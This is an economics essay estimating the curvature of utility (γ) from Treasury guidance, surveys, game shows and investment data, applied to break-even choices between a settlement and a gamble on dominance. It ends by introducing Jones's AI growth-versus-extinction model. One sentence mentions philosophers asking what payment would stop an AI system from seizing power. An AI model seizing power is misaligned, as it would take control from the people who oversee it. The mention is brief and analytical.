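HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets the elasticity of marginal utility at 1.0 for comparisons over time. With expected growth of 2% a year, this contributes 2 percentage points to the 3.5% rate at which British officials discount future benefits. The other 1.5 points reflect impatience and the risk of catastrophe. For comparisons between people, the Treasury uses 1.3, so an extra pound for a household with half the reference income counts as much as £2.46 for a household at that income.

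In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury published on 30 June 2026, Freeman and Groom (2026) consider 1 to 1.5 the plausible range for both uses and recommend 1.25 for both. The Treasury is free to reject their advice. They recommend a single value mainly for simplicity, so it isn't evidence that people treat time and inequality alike. The 1.25 also isn't meant to capture everything a government thinks about risk, because they deal with project risk separately. They would add 1 percentage point to a 2% risk-free rate for ordinary projects and subtract half a point for projects that pay off most in a disaster, such as pandemic preparations.

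American guidance has moved in the opposite direction. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget issued a new version of Circular A-4, its instructions for analysing regulations. It allowed agencies to give more weight to benefits for poorer groups, using a value of 1.4. A dollar for a group with half the median income counted as $2.64. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the office withdrew this version in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, which prescribes no such value.

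### Life satisfaction

A more direct approach is to survey people about how satisfied they are with their lives, often on a scale from 0 to 10, and compare the answers of people with different incomes but otherwise similar circumstances. If every doubling of income adds the same number of points, γ is 1. Suppose that going from $20,000 to $40,000 adds 0.5 points. Going from $40,000 to $80,000 then adds another 0.5 points if γ is 1, about 0.42 if γ is 1.26, and 0.25 if γ is 2. Researchers choose the γ that best fits the answers.

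*The marginal utility of income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2008) estimates risk aversion (γ) from life satisfaction in six surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. Two of the surveys followed the same people over time. Although the surveys were very different, their estimates all fell between 1.19 and 1.34, with a combined value of 1.26. *Risk Aversion at the Country Level* (Gandelman and Hernández-Murillo, 2015) uses the 2006 Gallup World Poll to estimate γ separately for 75 countries. The average was 0.98, but individual countries ranged from about 0 to 3.

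Both studies' estimates depend on the assumption that each point on the scale represents the same amount of utility. If points near the top of the scale are worth more than points near the bottom, the true γ is lower than the estimate. Suppose the satisfaction score S equals ln c. If the assumption is right, γ is 1. If utility is instead e^(S/2), which equals the square root of c, γ is 0.5. If it is −e^(−S), which equals −1/c, γ is 2. The survey answers would be the same in all three cases. Layard and his co-authors tested for a distortion of this kind and found only a small one, which lowered their estimate to 1.24.

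Surveys that compare people may also overstate how much satisfaction a thousandfold rise in everyone's income would add. Cheerful people may earn more because they are cheerful, and a high income may please people partly because their neighbours earn less. Separately, satisfaction may stop rising at very high incomes.

### Which values can stand in for risk aversion

The table converts every result into a value of γ. For consumption over time, γ is one divided by the measured response to interest rates.

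| Method | Estimate of γ | Curvature measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption and returns, economics journals (Elminejad and colleagues) | About 1 | Over risk |
| Consumption and returns, finance journals (Elminejad and colleagues) | 2 to 7 | Over risk |
| Household Euler equation without separation | 1 to 3 | Over risk and time together |
| Response of asset holders to interest rates (Havranek) | 2.5 to 3.3 | Over time |
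| Hours of work (Chetty) | 0.15 to 1.78, with an upper bound of about 2 | Over risk, if expected utility holds |
| Tax schedules (Evans) | About 1.4 | Between people |
| Tax schedules and other methods (Groom and Maddison) | About 1.5 | Mixed |
| British appraisal, existing values | 1 and 1.3 | Over time and between people |
| British appraisal, 2026 recommendation (Freeman and Groom) | 1.25 | Over time and between people |
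| American appraisal, 2023 to 2025 | 1.4 | Between people |
| Life satisfaction (Layard and co-authors) | 1.24 to 1.26 | Between people |
| Life satisfaction (Gandelman and Hernández-Murillo) | 0.98 on average | Between people |

Chetty's values are well suited to the break-even formulas because both are based on ranking options by average utility. A party that accepts this rule can use the values directly.

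A γ estimated from how people shift consumption over time can be used to measure risk aversion only if the same γ describes their attitude to risk. The evidence for this is mixed. Asset holders' response to interest rates implies a γ of about 3, which is within the range of risk aversion estimates from finance journals but three times the estimate from economics journals. Elminejad and colleagues therefore think a CRRA function with γ = 3 is reasonably consistent with the evidence in finance. They warn that an estimate of 1 for risk does not justify using logarithmic utility for saving decisions as well.

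Values of γ estimated by comparing people can be used to measure risk aversion when a party decides on behalf of a whole population. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that a fair judge should evaluate a society as if she had an equal chance of being anyone in it. For that judge, inequality between people is a risk, so the same γ applies to both. A government that wants the highest average satisfaction for its citizens could therefore use the survey values, as long as it trusts the satisfaction scale. The case for using values from tax schedules is weaker, because the schedules may reflect political pressure more than anyone's view of what money is worth.

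A government might still want to treat a gamble on dominance consistently with its other decisions, but its official values may not give a single answer. Suppose Britain could either accept a guaranteed half of the total after growth or gamble, with a 90% chance of taking everything and a 10% chance of being left with half of the total before growth. Under the Treasury's value for comparisons over time, Britain should accept the guaranteed half only if the total grew at least 512-fold. Under the Treasury's value for comparisons between people, 27-fold growth would be enough, and under the 1.25 that Freeman and Groom recommend, 35-fold growth would be.

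## Estimating risk aversion from choices over large stakes

The break-even formulas compare a sure amount with a gamble. Economists have studied the same choice in surveys, on television game shows, and in laboratory experiments with paid volunteers. When a large part of someone's income or wealth is at stake, typical values of γ range from about 1 to 6. Small bets are a poor guide because the γ that explains them can imply absurd choices over large sums.

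### Questions about lifetime income

The American Health and Retirement Study began in 1992 with people aged 51 to 61 and their spouses. It includes a question by the economists Barsky, Juster, Kimball and Shapiro, who described it in 1997. Respondents imagine that they are their family's only earner and have a job that guarantees their current income for life. They can switch to an equally good job with an even chance of doubling that income and an even chance of cutting it by a third. Those who would switch then consider the same choice with a possible cut of a half, and the others consider it with a possible cut of a fifth. Later surveys added cuts of a tenth and three quarters.

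If current income is 1, a person finds the two jobs equally good when

u(1) = ½ · u(2) + ½ · u(1 − cut)

At γ = 1 the left side is ln 1, or zero, so ln 2 + ln(1 − cut) must also be zero. Then 2 × (1 − cut) = 1, and the cut is one half. At γ = 2 utility is −1/c, and the condition becomes 1/2 + 1/(1 − cut) = 2. The person must keep two thirds of her income, so the cut is one third. Someone who accepts the gamble when the cut is a third but refuses it when the cut is a half therefore has a γ between 1 and 2.

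Kimball, Sahm and Shapiro (2008), in *Imputing Risk Tolerance From Survey Responses*, sorted people's answers in this way.

| Largest cut accepted | γ | Answers in 1994 | Answers in 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, not even a tenth | Above 7.5 | 43.4% | 44.8% |
| A tenth | 3.8 to 7.5 | 18.1% | 18.6% |
| A fifth | 2 to 3.8 | 13.5% | 15.3% |
| A third | 1 to 2 | 14.5% | 9.6% |
| A half | 0.3 to 1 | 6.3% | 6.1% |
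| Three quarters | Below 0.3 | 4.2% | 5.6% |

Most people look very cautious, but their answers aren't stable. Of the 693 people who answered in both 1992 and 1994, almost half changed category, and the correlation between their two answers was only 0.27. Kimball and colleagues assume that a person's true γ never changes, so they treat any change in her answers as error. They also assume that risk tolerance, which they define as 1/γ, follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

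The correction removes most of the extreme values. In the fitted curve, it lowers the share of people with a γ below 1 from about 13% to less than 1%, and the average γ from 34 to 8.2. The median falls only from 7.2 to 6.3, so it is the safer figure to use. But if people's attitudes change over two years, the correction treats some real variation as noise.

The original wording may also have made people seem too cautious, because some will turn down a new job to keep the one they have. From 1998 the survey instead asked people to imagine that they had to move for medical reasons and choose between two new jobs. Kimball and colleagues estimate that the old wording lowered measured risk tolerance by only 11%. The answers also have some connection with real behaviour. Kimball and colleagues estimate that households with the boldest answers held about four percentage points more of their financial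 wealth in shares than those with the most cautious answers. The average holding was 16%.

If γ = 6.3 and defeat would leave a party with 0.5, the party should prefer a guaranteed half of the total to a 90% chance of all of it once the total has grown only 1.5-fold. But respondents risked no real money, and a family that loses a third of its income for life may also lose its home. As with habit, their answers may reflect fear of falling below the standard of living they are used to more than the declining value of extra wealth.

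### Deal or No Deal

Contestants on the television show "Deal or No Deal" make choices involving real money. In the Dutch version, a contestant picks one of 26 closed briefcases, which contain prizes from €0.01 to €5 million. In each round she opens some of the others, revealing prizes she has not won, and a "banker" then offers to buy her briefcase. She can accept and leave with a sure amount, or refuse and keep a gamble on the remaining prizes. By the last round, the gamble is an even chance of either of two known sums.

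Refusing an early offer is weak evidence of how risk-averse a contestant is, because the first offer is usually less than a tenth of the average remaining prize and later offers approach the full average. Researchers therefore have to compare each offer with the offers a contestant can expect if she continues. *Deal or No Deal?* (Post, van den Assem and colleagues, 2008) makes this comparison for 151 contestants from the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. The average prize at the start was roughly €400,000 in the Dutch show, €25,000 in the German and €100,000 in the American.

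No German or American contestant accepted less than half the average remaining prize. In the third Dutch round, ten of the 51 contestants accepted offers that averaged 36% of it, with more than €400,000 at stake. Post and colleagues used the Dutch choices to estimate the sure amount that a typical contestant would accept in place of an even chance of a prize or nothing. That amount was 99.4% of the gamble's average payoff for a prize of €1,000, 94.6% for €10,000 and only 14.1%, or about €70,000, for €1 million.

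The γ this implies depends on how much other wealth the contestant takes into account. Post and colleagues' model fits the Dutch choices best if she adds €75,203 to every prize. A CRRA contestant who did so would need a γ of about 1.7 to match the figure for €10,000 and 1.9 to match the one for €1 million. If she ignored everything she owned, a γ of 0.74 would be enough for her to take €70,000 over an even chance of €1 million. If she counted €500,000, or 20 years of the median Dutch household's income, she would need a γ of about 6. The amounts sG, dG and ℓ in the break-even formulas are everything a party has, so the γ used with them should also come from a calculation that includes other wealth.

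Luck earlier in the game had a large effect on whether contestants accepted the banker's offers. Post and colleagues classed contestants as losers if they had opened so many valuable briefcases that even the best result in the next round would leave them with poor prospects, and as winners if even the worst result would leave them with good ones. Dutch losers accepted only 14% of offers, although the banker made them generous offers, compared with 25% for winners and 31% for everyone else. One contestant, Frank, saw his average remaining prize fall from €102,006 to €2,508 when he opened the briefcase with €500,000. He later refused a sure €6,000 for an even chance of €10 or €10,000, and won €10.

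Expected utility with a fixed utility function cannot explain this, because it predicts the same decision in the same choice whatever happened before. Post and colleagues did better with a version of prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. If Frank still measured his prospects against what he had expected to win, €6,000 felt like a loss, and only the gamble could recover some of it. The theory correctly predicted 85% of Dutch decisions, compared with 76% for expected utility. A party that has recently lost ground to a rival may likewise gamble when its γ implies that it should settle.

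*Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2010), a draft of an article published in 2012, studied the Italian version, whose prizes go up to €500,000. It found an average γ of about 1. Logarithmic utility fitted both large and small gambles well, while risk neutrality and γ = 2 fitted much worse. γ varied widely between individuals, with a standard deviation of around 1. An increase of one standard deviation, from γ = 1 to γ = 2, cuts the break-even multiple from 512 to 5.5 when the choice is between a guaranteed half of the total and a 90% chance of everything.

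One of their contestants, a housekeeper, held a box that was equally likely to contain €1 or €100,000. She refused €33,000 for it and won €1. Anyone with logarithmic utility and more than about €32,000 of other wealth should also refuse that offer, even though doing so looks reckless.

The Italian offers are harder to interpret than the others because the person making them knows what is in the contestant's box and tends to offer more when it contains a large prize. An offer therefore also gives the contestant information about the prize. *Risk Attitude in Real Decision Problems*, an analysis of 298 episodes of the same programme, finds that CARA utility, under which a person's attitude to gaining or losing a fixed amount doesn't depend on their wealth, fits the choices better than CRRA. If so, relative risk aversion keeps rising with the size of the prize, and an average of 1 is too low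 for larger stakes.

Estimates of risk aversion from older studies of other game shows vary. Bombardini and Trebbi cite an estimate of 4.8 from "Card Sharks" and values well above 3 from "Lingo", while a study of "Jeopardy!" could not rule out risk neutrality. They suspect that the first two estimates are too high because players had to work out complicated odds. On "Jeopardy!", players bet on their own knowledge, so overconfidence can look like a taste for risk.

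Game shows and income surveys may give different estimates partly because different people take part. American producers choose contestants for their personalities, and cautious people may never apply. The estimates may also differ because contestants go home no poorer than they arrived, whereas survey respondents could permanently lose much of their income by taking the new job. A party that would keep its present holdings after a defeat is in the contestant's position, which favours a γ of 1 to 2. If it would lose a large part of those holdings, the survey is the closer comparison.

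### Small bets and Rabin's theorem

Most laboratory experiments involve much smaller sums. In a widely copied format from Charles Holt and Susan Laury (2002), participants choose between two lotteries in each row of a list, and the chances change from row to row. Suppose the safer lottery pays $10 or $8, the riskier one pays $19 or $1, and the chance of the higher payment rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the tenth. If only these payments count, a risk-neutral person switches to the riskier lottery in the fifth row, a person with γ = 0.5 in the seventh and a person with γ = 1 in the eighth.

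Holt and Laury's participants were clearly risk-averse over modest sums. Post and colleagues calculated that game-show contestants with the same utility function as those participants would generally accept the banker's first offer, but none of the contestants in their sample did.

The economist Matthew Rabin had already proved, in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), that such a mismatch must arise if people rank bets by the utility of their total wealth. A simplified version of his argument assumes only that each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before. Suppose a woman refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich or poor she is.

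1. Her refusal means that the next $110 is worth no more to her than the last $100 she already owns.
2. A dollar is worth least at the top of the possible gain and most at the bottom of the possible loss. So a dollar when she is $110 richer is worth at most 100/110, or 10/11, of a dollar when she is $100 poorer.
3. Those two positions are $210 apart. Since she refuses the bet at every level of wealth, the value of a dollar must fall by at least one eleventh each time she gets $210 richer. Once she is $21,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it is worth to her today.
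4. Adding up the value of all possible gains gives at most 210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 210 × 11 = 2,310. No prize, however large, can be worth more to her than 2,310 times the value of a dollar today.
5. In the other direction, a dollar gains at least a tenth in value each time she gets $210 poorer. A loss of $1,680 therefore costs her at least 210 × (1 + 1.1 + … + 1.1⁷), or about 2,400 times the value of a dollar today.

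She must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or gaining a billion dollars. A similar conclusion follows even if she refuses the small bet only over a limited range of wealth. In one of Rabin's examples, a person refuses it whenever her wealth is between $100 and $300,000. If she has $290,000, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining $12 million.

Under CRRA, a person with $300,000 who is indifferent between accepting and rejecting the small bet has a γ of about 270. A party with that γ would take a guaranteed 0.505 over a gamble with a 90% chance of winning everything and a 10% chance of a defeat that leaves it with 0.5. Nobody should choose between war and a settlement on that basis, so the break-even formulas should not use estimates from small bets. Ignoring the person's other wealth would lower the estimate to an ordinary-looking number, but that number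 would describe only attitudes to the prize money.

### Replies to Rabin

Cox and Sadiraj replied in 2006 that the problem comes from applying expected utility to total wealth. Schechter (2006) summarises their argument in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*. The theory avoids the problem if utility depends on the income from each bet, because we then can't infer from a refused bet how much a dollar is worth at other levels of wealth. Critics object that this gives up expected utility, because measuring every outcome from a person's current position is the main idea of prospect theory. The reply also doesn't help a party that has to compare whole futures, because that party's payoffs are total resources.

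*Rejecting Small Gambles Under Expected Utility* defends expected utility theory by arguing that the paradox arises only for degrees of risk aversion that researchers do not find in practice. Someone with total resources of $2,000 and a γ of 1.8 would be indifferent to Rabin's small bet, and her other choices would not be absurd. The paradox requires people to refuse the same bet when they are far richer. Bombardini and Trebbi's evidence supports this defence, because their contestants were nearly risk-neutral when the prizes were below €18,000. But it does not explain why laboratory participants are cautious.

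Abandoning expected utility doesn't automatically solve the problem either. Safra and Segal (2008) showed in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that arguments similar to Rabin's apply to general alternatives.

### Loss aversion and probability weighting

Rabin suspected that people refuse small bets mainly because of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that losses count 1.955 times as much as gains on average, with a 95% range of 1.820 to 2.102.

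A person with this average degree of loss aversion will reject an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, even if she values an extra dollar equally at every level of wealth. She needs a possible gain of $195.50 to accept the bet. If a researcher leaves out loss aversion and fits a CRRA function to her choices, the estimated γ will depend on the size of the bet. It will be 47 if she risks 1% of her wealth, 4.8 if she risks 10%, and about 1 if she risks half. The estimate of 47 is close to the value researchers get from the simplest calculation using share prices.

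Loss aversion can thus explain a very high γ in a small bet, but it explains much less of a high γ in a large bet. Loss aversion alone could not produce the typical answer to the income question. Someone who weighs losses 1.955 times as heavily as gains would accept a gamble with even chances of doubling her income or cutting it by up to 51%, but most respondents refused gambles with far smaller cuts.

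People also misweigh probabilities. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) covers 812 estimates from 166 papers, with 52,000 people in 69 countries. People's average sensitivity to differences in probability is 0.68, where 1 would be accurate. Under one common weighting formula, the paper's averages imply that people give a 90% chance a weight of 81%, a 10% chance a weight of 18%, and an even chance a weight close to 50%.

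When the researchers' models allow for probability weighting, the average γ for gains is only 0.33. Suppose someone with that γ and the estimated weights values a 90% chance of a prize and a 10% chance of nothing. If a researcher assumes that she weights the 90% chance as 90%, her γ will appear to be 0.66, twice the true value. With a 10% chance of the prize, it will appear to be 0.10. With an even chance, as in the income question and the last round of the game shows, the error almost disappears, which counts in favour of those estimates. A party that enters its true chance of winning in the break-even formulas should not also use a γ inflated by other people's underweighting of a 90% chance.

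The average of 0.33 is no more suitable for a gamble on dominance, because at any level of growth it would make a guaranteed half of the total a worse choice than a 90% chance of all of it. The estimates also depend on how the questions are asked, which shouldn't affect a person's real attitude to risk. Imai and colleagues found that the experimental method was the best single predictor of the estimates, and that lists of choices gave a lower γ than separate questions about pairs of options.

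Raising the stakes in the laboratory tends to make people more cautious. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2005), in *Do the Wealthy Risk More Money?*, found that many people seek risk over small sums and avoid it over large ones. Lefebvre, Vieider and Villeval (2009), in *Incentive Effects on Risk Attitude in Small Probability Prospects*, found that people's usual preference for long shots weakened sharply when more money was at stake.

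Fehr-Duda, Bruhin and colleagues (2010), in *Rationality on the rise*, traced the increase in risk aversion at higher stakes mainly to probability weighting rather than to a rise in γ, because most of their participants gave less weight to the chance of a gain when the gain was large. If that is the cause, a party that reasons correctly about the probabilities could keep the same γ for larger prizes, at least over the range that experiments cover.

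## Checking whether the coefficient holds for very large gains

A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, and most estimates of γ come from much smaller changes. Consumption usually moves by a few per cent a year in the share-price studies, and the best outcome in the Health and Retirement Study's question is a doubled income. In the Dutch game show, contestants' choices are best fitted by assuming €75,203 of other wealth, so winning €1 million would have left a contestant with about 14 times that amount, which is still fewer than four doublings. CRRA utility assumes that the same γ applies to the remaining doublings, and Rabin's theorem gives a reason to distrust this kind of extrapolation.

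γ could change as a party gets richer. If it is higher at high levels, taking all of a huge total adds less to half of it than the CRRA formula implies, and the settlement looks better. If γ is lower there, the gamble looks better.

### Risk-taking as people get richer

An investor with CRRA utility puts the same fraction of her money into risky assets whether she has $10,000 or $10 million, leaving aside wages and trading costs. In the simplest models this fraction is inversely proportional to γ. Economists can therefore test whether γ is constant by checking whether the fraction changes with wealth.

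Brunnermeier and Nagel (2006), in *Do Wealth Fluctuations Generate Time-Varying Risk Aversion?*, followed American households from 1984 to 2003 to test habit models, in which a household keeps enough safe assets to pay for its accustomed spending and takes risks only with the rest. These models predict that the fraction of assets held in risky investments rises with wealth, but it hardly changed. For a household with half of its liquid assets in shares, a 10% rise in wealth changed the fraction from 50% to 49.87%. Large changes in wealth had no more effect than small ones. When Brunnermeier and Nagel allowed households several years to react, the largest estimate was a rise from 50% to 50.4%. They also cite a 2006 study by Sahm, who found that people's answers to the lifetime income question didn't change with their wealth. Chiappori and Paiella (2008), in *Relative Risk Aversion Is Constant*,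 likewise found only a small and statistically insignificant effect of wealth among Italian households.

These results are weaker than they look, because households rarely adjust their investments. Brunnermeier and Nagel found that changes in the risky fraction mostly came from movements in share prices and cash balances, after which households did not rebalance. If people pay little attention to their portfolios, their attitude to risk can change without visibly affecting what they hold.

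Other studies find that γ falls with wealth. *Twin Picks* (Calvet and Sodini, 2014) compared about 23,000 Swedish twins, who share much of their upbringing and some or all of their genes. If one twin had 10% more financial wealth than the other, her risky fraction was about 2% higher, for example 51% instead of 50%. The effect fell from 2.9% among the poorest quarter of twin pairs to 1% among the richest. But comparing twins can't rule out that the richer twin was richer because she took more risk.

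The answer also depends on how researchers isolate changes in wealth. Calvet and Sodini report that an earlier Swedish study found no effect when it used income growth and inheritances, as Brunnermeier and Nagel had, but a positive effect when it used investment returns. Paya and Wang's *Wealth fluctuations and investment in risky assets* also reports different results for British households depending on the measure.

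Meeuwis (2020), in *Wealth Fluctuations and Risk Preferences*, argues that such studies need to account for future wages. A steady wage is like a safe investment. Someone whose savings grow while her wage stays the same has relatively less of this safe income, so she should hold a smaller fraction of her savings in shares even if her γ is constant. A pay rise should have the opposite effect, and with a constant γ the two responses should cancel out. Meeuwis used records of American retirement investors from 2006 to 2018 and found instead that pay rises increased the fraction in shares by more than investment gains reduced it. In the model he fitted to these responses, a permanent 10% rise in income lowers γ by 1.7%.

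Losses of wealth give a similar result. In *Risk Aversion and Wealth*, Paravisini and Rappoport estimated γ from the choices of investors on a lending website. The median estimate was 1.62 and the average was 2.85. γ rose when the investors lost housing wealth.

The very rich take the most risk. *Rich Pickings?* (Bach, Calvet and Sodini, 2020) examined the assets of every Swedish household. It estimated that the poorest tenth could expect to earn 2.2 percentage points a year more than the risk-free rate, while the richest 0.01% could expect 7.9. It found no sign that the rich were better at choosing investments, so the extra return was mainly a reward for risk. According to an earlier summary by the researchers in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, risky assets made up 21% of the median household's portfolio and 95% of the portfolios of the top 0.01%.

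This is evidence against a γ that rises with wealth, but it doesn't prove that γ falls. Bold people are more likely to become very rich, and many of the richest own large private businesses. But Bach and colleagues found that the link between wealth and expected returns was as strong within pairs of twins as in the whole population, so differences in family background can't explain all of it. A billionaire who will never spend most of her money can also risk it without endangering her consumption. Her γ for wealth may then be low while her γ for consumption is high, and the break-even formulas require the γ for consumption.

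### Happiness among the very rich

For *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021), Matthew Killingsworth collected 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed Americans. Their moment-to-moment happiness and overall life satisfaction both rose linearly with the logarithm of income, as steeply for high earners as for low earners. If the scale is accurate, γ is 1 throughout this income range. A later analysis found a plateau only among the least happy people. For the other 80% to 85%, according to Nautilus' *Does more money make us happier*, a 10% rise in income went with the same rise in happiness at every income level.

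Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) then compared a large American sample with two groups of wealthy people, one of 49 and one of 2,129. CBS News reports that the wealthy had assets of $3 million to $7.9 million. They were substantially happier than the larger sample, and BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) reports that they were happier even than people who earned more than $500,000 a year.

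Happiness that keeps rising with income does not show that γ stays at 1, because utility rises with income at any γ. Someone whose income grows from $1 million to $10 million gains 2.3 units under logarithmic utility, where a doubling is worth 0.69. If γ is 2 above $1 million, she gains 0.9, which is still more than an ordinary earner gains from a doubling. Telling the two cases apart would require measuring precisely how fast happiness rises at the highest incomes, and samples of very rich people are small. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues describe an older survey of 49 people from the 1983 Forbes list, each worth over $125 million, who were only somewhat happier than average earners in the same areas.

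Happiness scales also have a maximum score. If each doubling of income adds half a point on a scale from 0 to 10, a person who starts at 7 reaches the top after six doublings, or 64-fold growth. The survey can't measure any benefit from the next four doublings, even if they improve her life.

### How much money people say they want

If people want only a limited amount of money, γ must eventually exceed 1. In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* (2022), Bain and Bongiorno asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their "absolutely ideal" life. Only a minority had unlimited wants. According to Cosmos' *Who wants to be a billionaire*, most people in 86% of the countries chose $10 million or less, and in some countries the typical ideal was as low as $1 million.

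Taken literally, these answers imply that a party should prefer a settlement to any gamble on dominance once the settlement gives every member their ideal amount, because a larger prize would add nothing and any risk of defeat would be too great. Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* also lists satiable desires as a reason for value to level off faster than the logarithm.

But an ideal amount shows only where utility becomes flat or nearly flat, not how the curve bends before that point. Someone who is risk-neutral up to $10 million and indifferent to anything beyond it would name $10 million. So might someone with $100,000 and a γ of 2, because $10 million would give her 99% of the greatest possible gain in utility. Yet the two would make very different choices about gambles over smaller amounts.

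The question also doesn't ask anyone to give anything up, so a person who names $10 million may still work hard for the eleventh million. Wants may also grow as people get richer. Bain and Bongiorno challenge this idea in a later paper, *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, which reanalyses 16 years of American surveys. In CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?* they say journals have resisted publishing it, partly because economists treat insatiable wants as a founding principle. Even if they are right about individuals, a government may want resources for defence, a larger population or projects that no individual would think of when describing an ideal life.

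### Drexler's two doublings

In his footnote, Drexler claims, without citing a survey, that most people would care far more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about doubling a windfall of $100 million. Logarithmic utility rules out this difference because it values every doubling equally.

The simplest explanation is a constant γ above 1, and γ need not be much larger than 1. The first doubling is worth 1000^(γ−1) times as much as the second, or twice as much if γ is 1.1 and ten times as much if γ is 1.33.

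A γ that rises with resources explains the preference equally well. If utility is logarithmic up to $1 million a year and γ is 2 above that, the first doubling is worth about 139 times as much as the second.

Testing Drexler's own explanation, that value depends on a person's current position, would require offering someone the same gamble before and after she became rich. A fixed utility function predicts the same choice both times, whether its γ is constant or rising.

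His three outcomes of $100,000, $100 million and $200 million are in the same proportions as 0.5, 500 and 1,000, the payoffs from defeat, an equal split and dominance after thousandfold growth. We can therefore use his amounts to restate the gamble. Suppose a woman is sure of $100 million a year, but can try for $200 million at the risk of falling back to $100,000. Under logarithmic utility, she should accept a risk of up to 9.1%. Anyone who thinks that risk is too high is more risk-averse over this range than logarithmic utility implies.

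### If γ rises at high levels

Suppose a party's utility is logarithmic up to ten times what it holds today, and its γ is 2 beyond that point. If it holds half of today's total, the switch comes at 5. Matching the height and slope of the two curves there gives

u(c) = ln c, for c up to 5

u(c) = ln 5 + 1 − 5/c, for c above 5

With thousandfold growth, a guaranteed half and a winner that takes everything, the utilities are

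- defeat: u(0.5) = −0.6931
- settlement: u(500) = 2.5994
- dominance: u(1,000) = 2.6044

The break-even probability is therefore

p* = (2.5994 + 0.6931) / (2.6044 + 0.6931) = 0.998

With logarithmic utility throughout, the party needed a 0.909 chance of victory to justify the gamble, so it should have tolerated a 9.1% chance of defeat. That tolerance drops to 0.15% here, although the party's attitude to risk is the same for gains up to tenfold. The break-even growth multiple drops from 512 to 17 for a 90% chance of victory, and from 6 × 10^29, which no economy will ever reach, to 153 for a 99% chance.

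If the switch comes at 100 times today's holdings, p* is 0.991, and at 1,000 times it is 0.93. A γ that rises only beyond the size of the settlement has little effect on p*.

The same function can represent Drexler's idea that value depends on a party's current position. Suppose the switch always comes at ten times a party's current holdings. Before the growth, a party with a 95% chance of victory should settle, because p* is 0.998. Once it has received its 500, the switch moves to 5,000, all three outcomes lie in the logarithmic range, and p* drops to 0.909. If it still has a 95% chance of victory and would keep 0.5 after a defeat, it should now break the agreement and fight. A settlement with such a party is safe only if it can't break the agreement later.

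### If γ falls at high levels

γ might also fall below 1 as resources grow. A government could run out of ways to make its citizens richer and turn to goals that need resources in proportion, such as supporting as many people as possible. Suppose its utility is again logarithmic up to 5, but γ is 0.5 beyond that:

u(c) = ln 5 + 2 · (√(c/5) − 1), for c above 5

With the same payoffs, p* is 0.71 instead of 0.909. A party with a 90% chance of victory should therefore gamble at every level of growth. More growth can make a settlement less attractive, because p* peaks at 0.74 when the total has grown about ninefold, then falls back towards 0.71. A party with a 72% chance of victory should settle if the total grows between about 6-fold and 54-fold, and gamble otherwise.

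The investment studies suggest a slower decline. The table applies their estimates to a party whose γ is 2 at its present holdings, assuming that γ is inversely proportional to the risky fraction of a portfolio. It gives the party's γ after a thousandfold rise in its holdings, and p* for the same gamble.

| Estimate | γ after a thousandfold rise | p* |
|---|---|---|
| Brunnermeier and Nagel, immediate response | 2.4 | 0.9999 |
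| Constant γ | 2 | 0.9995 |
| Brunnermeier and Nagel, largest delayed response | 1.3 | 0.991 |
| Calvet and Sodini, richest quarter | 1.0 | 0.976 |
| Meeuwis | 0.58 | 0.875 |
| Calvet and Sodini, average | 0.50 | 0.839 |

A decline in γ too small to notice over a 10% pay rise can therefore turn a strong case for settling into a weaker one than logarithmic utility gives. Every case except constant γ extrapolates estimates based on ordinary differences in wealth to a thousandfold range. These cases show how much the result could change if γ isn't constant, but they don't predict γ.

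The result also depends on why γ falls. In a habit model, the twins' behaviour implies that habit ties up only about 9% of the richest quarter's wealth. As wealth grows, that share shrinks towards zero and γ stops falling. γ then falls only from 2 to 1.8, and p* is 0.999 instead of 0.976. The twins' choices fit this explanation better than one in which γ keeps falling at the same rate, because their response to wealth weakens as they get richer. On present evidence, a constant γ is a reasonable starting assumption for thousandfold gains. But a party that relies on a γ of 2 to reject a gamble with very good odds should check whether it would still reject the gamble if its γ fell towards 1 as it grew richer.

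## Published calculations of the same kind and why they differ

Economists have used the same method to ask whether faster growth from AI is worth a risk of human extinction, and philosophers have used it to ask what payment would stop an AI system from seizing power. Their answers depend as heavily on the curvature of utility as the break-even growth multiple does.

### Faster growth at the risk of extinction

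In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a planner who controls a powerful AI system and must decide how many years to run it, aiming for the highest average utility for everyone. Each year raises consumption by 10%, about five times the usual rate, and carries a 1% chance of killing everybody. To keep the algebra simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that the survivors then consume the same amount forever. The figures below come from this working paper, which Jones later published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

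At consumption c, another year of AI adds g · c · u′(c) to utility if all goes well, where g is the growth rate and u′(c) is the value of an extra unit of consumption. It costs δ · u(c), where δ is the yearly risk of extinction and death has a utility of zero. The planner should stop when the two are equal:

u(c) / (c · u′(c)) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today, because they value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume around $40,000. The right side is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. The planner therefore runs the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption.

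With logarithmic utility, the value of life rises one-for-one with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, to raise the value of life from 6 to 10. At γ = 2 the value of life is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's, so a 57% rise in consumption is enough.

| γ | Consumption when the planner stops | Years of AI | Total risk of extinction |
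|---|---|---|---|
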